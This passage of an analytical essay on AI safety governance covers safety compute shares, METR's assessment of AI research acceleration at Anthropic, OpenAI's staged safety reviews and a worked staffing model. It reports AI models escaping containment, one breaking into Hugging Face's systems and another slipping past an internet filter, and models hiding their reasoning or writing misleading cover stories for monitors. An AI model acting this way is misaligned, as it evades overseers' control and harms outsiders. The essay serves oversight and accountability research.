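| Safety research and an eighth of capability research | research computing | 18% |

The last row assumes that an eighth of the capability research also makes models safer, which is quite possible. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something unwanted and easier to sell.

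The right definition of safety resources depends on what a company has promised. Misuse classifiers help keep a promise to stop criminals from using the company's models, but they contribute little to a promise to solve the control of superintelligence. This is why the wording of OpenAI's 20% pledge mattered so much.

Safety staff are no easier to count. An engineer who spends half the week on misuse filters could count as one safety worker, half of one or none. Z.ai's answer that it had "10+" technical safety staff therefore means little without a list of the jobs it included. Counts of university papers have the same problem, since a paper on instruction-following could be classed as safety or capabilities research. A government AI safety body's budget is easier to count because the body works only on safety.

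Dean and Larsen want companies to log every computing job, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. Companies would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects they had classed as adding no capabilities. With extra precautions, Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of all computing, an auditor could easily tell whether capability research had fallen from 66% to 20%, as in their example of a company that slows down, but could not be sure that safety research had doubled from 4% to 8%.

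### Why a share does not reveal a gap

The 6% figure measures only what is available for safety work, not what any promise requires. The share can also rise without any additional safety work. If the imaginary company cut its capability research to 20% of its computing and left safety research at 4%, safety's share of research would rise from 6% to 17%.

The share of research computing used for safety can also fall while safety work grows. Suppose a company's research computing triples from 100 units to 300, and the safety share drops from 10% to 6%. Safety research grows from 10 units to 18, while capability research grows from 90 to 282. Whether the company is better prepared depends on whether the danger grows with capability research, and how quickly.

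Computing at the leading companies is growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that the four largest cloud companies are on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Much of that infrastructure will serve customers, so comparing the total with a safety budget would exaggerate the imbalance. A fairer comparison would follow safety and capability research at the same company for several years, using the same definitions throughout. Anthropic's figure could start such a series, but it covers only one week in July, so it can't show a trend.

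The source of extra safety computing also matters, because two companies that give safety research the same share of their chips may face different dangers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capability research delays more capable models and gives safety researchers more time to learn, while taking them from customers leaves the models' arrival dates unchanged.

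Gan's results depend on the assumed level of danger. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, spending early on safety at customers' expense reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same budget reduces it to 14%. These figures are outputs of a simplified model, not forecasts. Nobody could tell from a company's safety share alone which of these starting risks applied.

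### METR inside Anthropic

An assessor also needs to know how quickly models are improving, since that limits how long safety teams have to prepare. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR gave the inspection the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. The inspectors interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training, computing and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the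 unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own scores for them.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an Epoch AI measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated an unreleased model to when most employees could use it, then compared the trend since October 2025 with the earlier one. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to 29, which is the 1.9-fold speed-up.

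The evidence for a lasting change of pace depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been just a single jump, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself).

The result is less certain than a figure of 1.9 suggests:

| Calculation | Speed-up |
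|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

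METR also used the interviews and internal data, much of which it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, their average estimate was that its best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. One Anthropic researcher explained that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's acceleration.

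An earlier note by METR (2026) on researchers' productivity suggests why the amount they produce can be misleading. AI helps people write a lot of low-stakes code that they would not have bothered to write before, and this code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. If a researcher used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 1,000, but the extra 900 are worth a tenth as much per line, output has risen tenfold while its value has not quite doubled. Research also needs computing power, which does not increase when people write code faster. METR guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research.

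METR guessed that in October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

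The published evidence makes some acceleration very likely, but it fits a modest speed-up nearly as well as a doubling. The case for a doubling therefore rests partly on METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

### What a faster pace does to testing

Time is one of the resources a safety plan needs, and at a faster pace, more changes in the same number of weeks. During METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company's score would have risen by about 3 points at the old pace and about 6 at the new one. To keep the rise to 3 points, METR would have had to finish its inspection in less than six weeks.

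The delay before publication adds to this. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July and appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. At 29 points a year, that is about 9 points of progress, compared with fewer than 5 at the old pace. Anthropic may also leave up to six months between risk reports, and six months now brings about as much progress as a full year did before October 2025.

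Testers can recover some of the time by using AI, which may write test code or search logs much faster than a person can. But it can't do much to speed up a company's legal review or free up a busy researcher for an interview. A rise in the index also doesn't correspond directly to a rise in danger, because the index mostly measures tasks with clear answers. A model might gain 6 points without getting better at anything a safety team worries about, or cross an important threshold after gaining one point.

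### Anthropic's own reports

METR had already criticised a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which might give earlier warning.

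Anthropic told the public in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it also disclosed that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and internal systems.

The private version, which METR could read, was less definite about the speed-up. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

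Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubled pace. The central estimate of 1.97 is just below that, but the uncertainty is wide, so the company may well have crossed it. The public wording did not show how close the company was. It was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out the uncertainty.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, wrote that they seemed to have crossed it. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

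Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His point about the estimate is fair, and it is also a reason to publish the uncertainty that was in the private report.

The three kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. Anthropic's 6% figure shows how much research computing the company says it gave to safety in one week. In its risk reports, the company can draw on everything it knows, but it decides what to leave out. METR found the difference in wording between the public and private reports because it could compare them, and public data would not have revealed it. METR could not tell readers whether Anthropic had enough people or chips to keep its safety promises at the faster pace, and it lost one chance to find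 out.

### Who pays, who asks and who may publish

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped this part midway through the inspection, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about it, so Anthropic was not suppressing an unwelcome finding, but no outsider has checked Anthropic's 6% figure.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic. It accepted free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models, and used them mostly to analyse data. METR says on its website that other developers have also given it access and tokens. Although no fee is at stake, a company that METR annoys could withdraw the access its work depends on. METR raised this risk itself when it criticised the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with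 Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The terms of METR's work have varied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report.

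| Work | What METR could see | Rights over the text | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company report | Internal models and non-public evidence | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence but could not edit | Almost no important redactions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit | METR approved the final wording |
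| Misalignment review | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Acceleration assessment | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

In these cases, the inspection with the widest access to data about Anthropic's research also lost the most evidence to redactions, probably because data on how to train models faster are valuable to competitors. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers of the acceleration assessment know which conclusions to take on trust. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

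*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published two months before the assessment, concluded that it was not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in the company and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objected that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for this role. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR had disclosed, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought the rules that bind accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic.

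The later record weakens the argument about independence. METR found fault with two of Anthropic's risk reports in one year and told readers how much the company had removed from the November assessment. METR might still have been harsher with a company it wasn't friendly with, but it was evidently willing to embarrass Anthropic. Gyges had a stronger argument about staff and authority. Two and a half people could study one question in 11 weeks, but they couldn't supervise a company, and a bank usually can't tell its supervisor to drop an awkward line of inquiry.

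Anthropic also withheld the redacted material from legislators. On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

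Anthropic has a good reason not to publish details that would help other developers go faster, since that could leave everyone with less time for safety. That reason applies less to showing the details to a few people bound to secrecy, and White did not offer the committee a confidential reading. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company, which would at least take the decision away from Anthropic.

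Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators would give several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor measures such as computing allocation, so they could complete the check that METR had to abandon. But Anthropic would still be granting the access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

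## A trial assessment of one AI safety commitment

In November 2026 OpenAI published a safety rule specific enough to try the method on. The rule requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The small net assessment below illustrates the method and is not an audit. It uses public information about the rule and invented staffing figures.

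### The rule and the pause before it

The rule appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, describes the three stages and the main protections in each:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
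| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. Staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. METR had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do nothing to catch a model misbehaving in training or internal use. Because OpenAI's review comes earlier, it partly addresses that objection.

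Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, are supposed to support these decisions, but they are still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called them "an aspirational north star", and the company was still writing the framework for them.

Two failures preceded the rule. In July a research model got around its controls during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, but it "assumed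 that the model could not access the live internet", according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), and that assumption was false.

### Restating the promise as a task

A manager could satisfy "every model must pass a review" by glancing at a summary and signing it. In a more useful version of the task, before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers must find any danger serious enough to stop it, and the company must then hold the model back. The promise fails if the review comes too late or misses the danger, or if someone overrules it.

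Neither of the year's two escapes fits this task, because both models were still in the research stage and got out before a review for staff use would have taken place. To address that problem, OpenAI wants documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) continues. An assessor should therefore count three reviews for each model, one for the training run and one for each move between stages.

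### The means

OpenAI gave no count of its technical safety staff in the latest *AI Safety Index*. But its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

The best computing figure is for monitoring, which supplies some of the evidence for a review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this overhead as "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work used half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% of the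 total.

The time allowed for review is harder to establish. OpenAI has sometimes given up weeks of progress. Before the September pause, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. But both pauses followed problems, so they don't show how long an ordinary review lasts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025, now under revision) divides authority over safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends them, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee has real power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

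It is less clear who can stop staff from using a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that the advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, which suggests it doesn't have to. OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter about training runs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), they recommend that several senior managers examine the safety case and that each be able to veto the run. They also recommend that the managers in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A similar veto over giving staff access to a model would make the later reviews much more credible.

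### What pushes against the reviewers

Some of the opposition is commercial. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios and found that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first. Some insiders thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

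An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. The article is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but it does not show that anyone has overruled a reviewer. It matters more as evidence of the debate over keeping the strongest models for internal use only. If OpenAI did that, the review before staff use would be the last one a model had to pass, and the board committee's power to halt releases would no longer help.

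The models themselves are the other source of opposition. Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. OpenAI tests how easy a model is to monitor, partly by checking whether it writes down an intention to cheat. A model that has learned to leave out such intentions could look safer on that test than one that states them.

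### Trends and asymmetries

OpenAI's ability to notice and stop a misbehaving model has improved since the summer:

| When | How the problem came to light | How quickly OpenAI acted |
|---|---|---|
| July | An internal software service became unstable | Security response began the next day |
| 20 September | Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes | Staff stopped the job about 2.5 hours later |
| November, by design | Monitoring | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order |

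Constantin, citing chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that OpenAI was not running monitoring on the July model because it had underestimated the model. By September the alarm worked, but the response was slow. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. If that rule covered the September alert, as one would expect when a model has reached the internet, the company took more than four times the 30 minutes allowed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

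The 35 seconds in the last row starts only when someone gives the order, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.5 hours, much of which people may have spent deciding what to do. It is also a design figure, and the response could take longer in a real emergency.

The work is probably getting harder at the same time. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. There is no equivalent measurement for OpenAI, but the company wrote in August that frontier capabilities were "rapidly accelerating".

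Several asymmetries favour the other side. Defenders have to close every gap in a network, while the September agent needed only one. A delay costs the company money at once, but some of the harm from a wrong approval falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers also use models in ways the public does not. They ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A review that tests one agent at a time may miss what thousands do together.

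The reviewers also have advantages that Cold War analysts of the Soviet army lacked. They can replay past work, inspect a model's internal activity, and run the same test thousands of times.

### The workload in invented numbers

Suppose a company develops four frontier models a year. It reviews each one three times, and a review takes 30 person-weeks. The year's work comes to

4 × 3 × 30 = 360 person-weeks

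Ten reviewers who each work 46 weeks supply 460 person-weeks, so the company has 100 to spare. If it develops eight models, it needs 720 person-weeks and is 260 short, leaving 36% of the work undone.

| Scenario | Person-weeks needed | Available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models a year | 360 | 460 | −100 (covered) |
| Eight models a year | 720 | 460 | 260 |
| Eight models, reviews twice as fast | 360 | 460 | −100 (covered) |
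| The same, plus 5 weeks per review to check the AI's work | 480 | 460 | 20 |
| Three reviews due in the same six weeks | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The third row assumes that AI doubles the reviewers' productivity, so a review takes 15 person-weeks. This restores the balance only if the faster reviews are as good as the slow ones. In the fourth row, people spend five more person-weeks on each review checking the AI's work. The shortage then returns, because with eight models the ten reviewers have at most about 19 person-weeks for each review.

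A faster review that simply misses more would be worse, because the calculation would show a surplus while the promise failed.

In the last row, three reviews fall due at the same time, which might happen even at four models a year. They need 90 person-weeks of work, but ten people can do only 60 in six weeks. The company would have to delay a model, shorten the reviews or borrow staff, and an annual total would not show the shortfall.

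### When enough reviewers are not enough

A fully staffed review can still let a dangerous model through. Suppose 100 dangerous models each receive a complete review. If the tests detect the danger in 60 of them, and the leadership accepts 70% of the reviewers' refusals to approve a release, the company stops 42 and lets 58 through. Doubling the number of reviewers would not change this result if they ran the same tests and had no more authority. Tests that detected the danger in 90 of the models would raise the number stopped to 63. If the leadership accepted no refusals, the company would stop none of the models, however good the tests were.

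OpenAI's record suggests that detection is the more pressing problem. The company underestimated the July model and did not foresee the gap that the September agent used. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another OpenAI model, built to work alone for long periods. Limited use by staff revealed failures that existing tests had missed, so the company withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on those failures and restored limited access. In each case OpenAI misjudged or only partly understood what its model could do, and more person-weeks might or might not have corrected this.

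### The diagnosis

Marshall's four questions make it easier to keep the stronger conclusions apart from the weaker ones.

We have fairly high confidence that there is a problem, because OpenAI has not yet shown that it can do what the rule requires. A safety case failed in September, and the new arrangements are only weeks old. None of this is evidence that anyone has broken the rule.

The size of the problem is unknown. The workload is invented, so it can show how a shortage could arise but not how OpenAI is actually staffed.

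Containment is improving (moderate confidence) because the company has added layers of isolation and a central way to stop jobs. It is unknown whether the reviews are keeping up with the models.

The main cause is probably that OpenAI's tests and assumptions lag behind its models. We can be moderately confident of this at best, because the known failures are the ones the company found and published, and a shortage of reviewers or a timid advisory group would be harder to see from outside.

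| Means | What is public | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The four outside assessors | Number of staff reviewers and their other duties |
| Time | The pauses in 2026 | Number of models reviewed and the length of a review |
| Computing | Monitoring overhead of about 20% | Computing reserved for reviews |
| Authority | Who advises, decides and oversees; two formal requests for delay | Who can block staff use, and how often reviewers say no |
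| Tests | The general types of test | How often a model passes and later proves dangerous |

A log of completed reviews would change the diagnosis more than any other single disclosure. For each review, OpenAI would list the dates, the person-weeks spent, the reviewers' recommendation, the leadership's decision, and any serious problem discovered afterwards. It could leave out technical details that would help a hacker or a competitor, and the outside assessors could check the entries.

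Suppose the log covered reviews of 20 models, and the leadership had accepted the reviewers' refusals to approve three of them. Confidence in the reviewers' authority would rise a good deal. If serious problems had later turned up in five of the 17 models that passed, confidence in the tests would fall. A log with no refusals would be harder to interpret, because the models might all have been safe or the reviewers might have been reluctant to object. It would still provide a real workload figure to replace the invented one.

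### The same steps for a government

The notification rule in the European Union's AI Act is a convenient comparison. Stated as a task, the rule means the European Commission must learn of every model above the law's computing threshold early enough to act.

Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, the Commission has authority that comes from law rather than from the company's own leadership. But it also needs to detect models that nobody reports, and in 2024 Reuel, Soder and colleagues could not find a way to do this. Developers therefore have an information advantage, since they know how much computing they have used and the Commission may not. As computing grows, more developers will cross the threshold and the Commission will have more to track.

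The Commission can learn of a model without detection tools if the developer reports it. But it has a gap in its ability to detect a model when the developer hides it or undercounts its computing, and hiring more people to read notifications will not close that gap. Confidence in this assessment is moderate because the evidence about detection tools is two years old. The most useful disclosure would be whether the Commission has ever discovered an unreported model, and how.

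The steps carry over reasonably well, although they lead to a different weak point. OpenAI's reviewers can examine the model but may not be able to reject it, and the Commission, which has legal power, may not know that the model exists. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since it also wants governments to harmonise their rules.

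Staff use is a weak point in both cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under European and Californian law, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. If OpenAI kept its strongest models for its own staff, the Commission might also lose much of what it could learn from those assessments.
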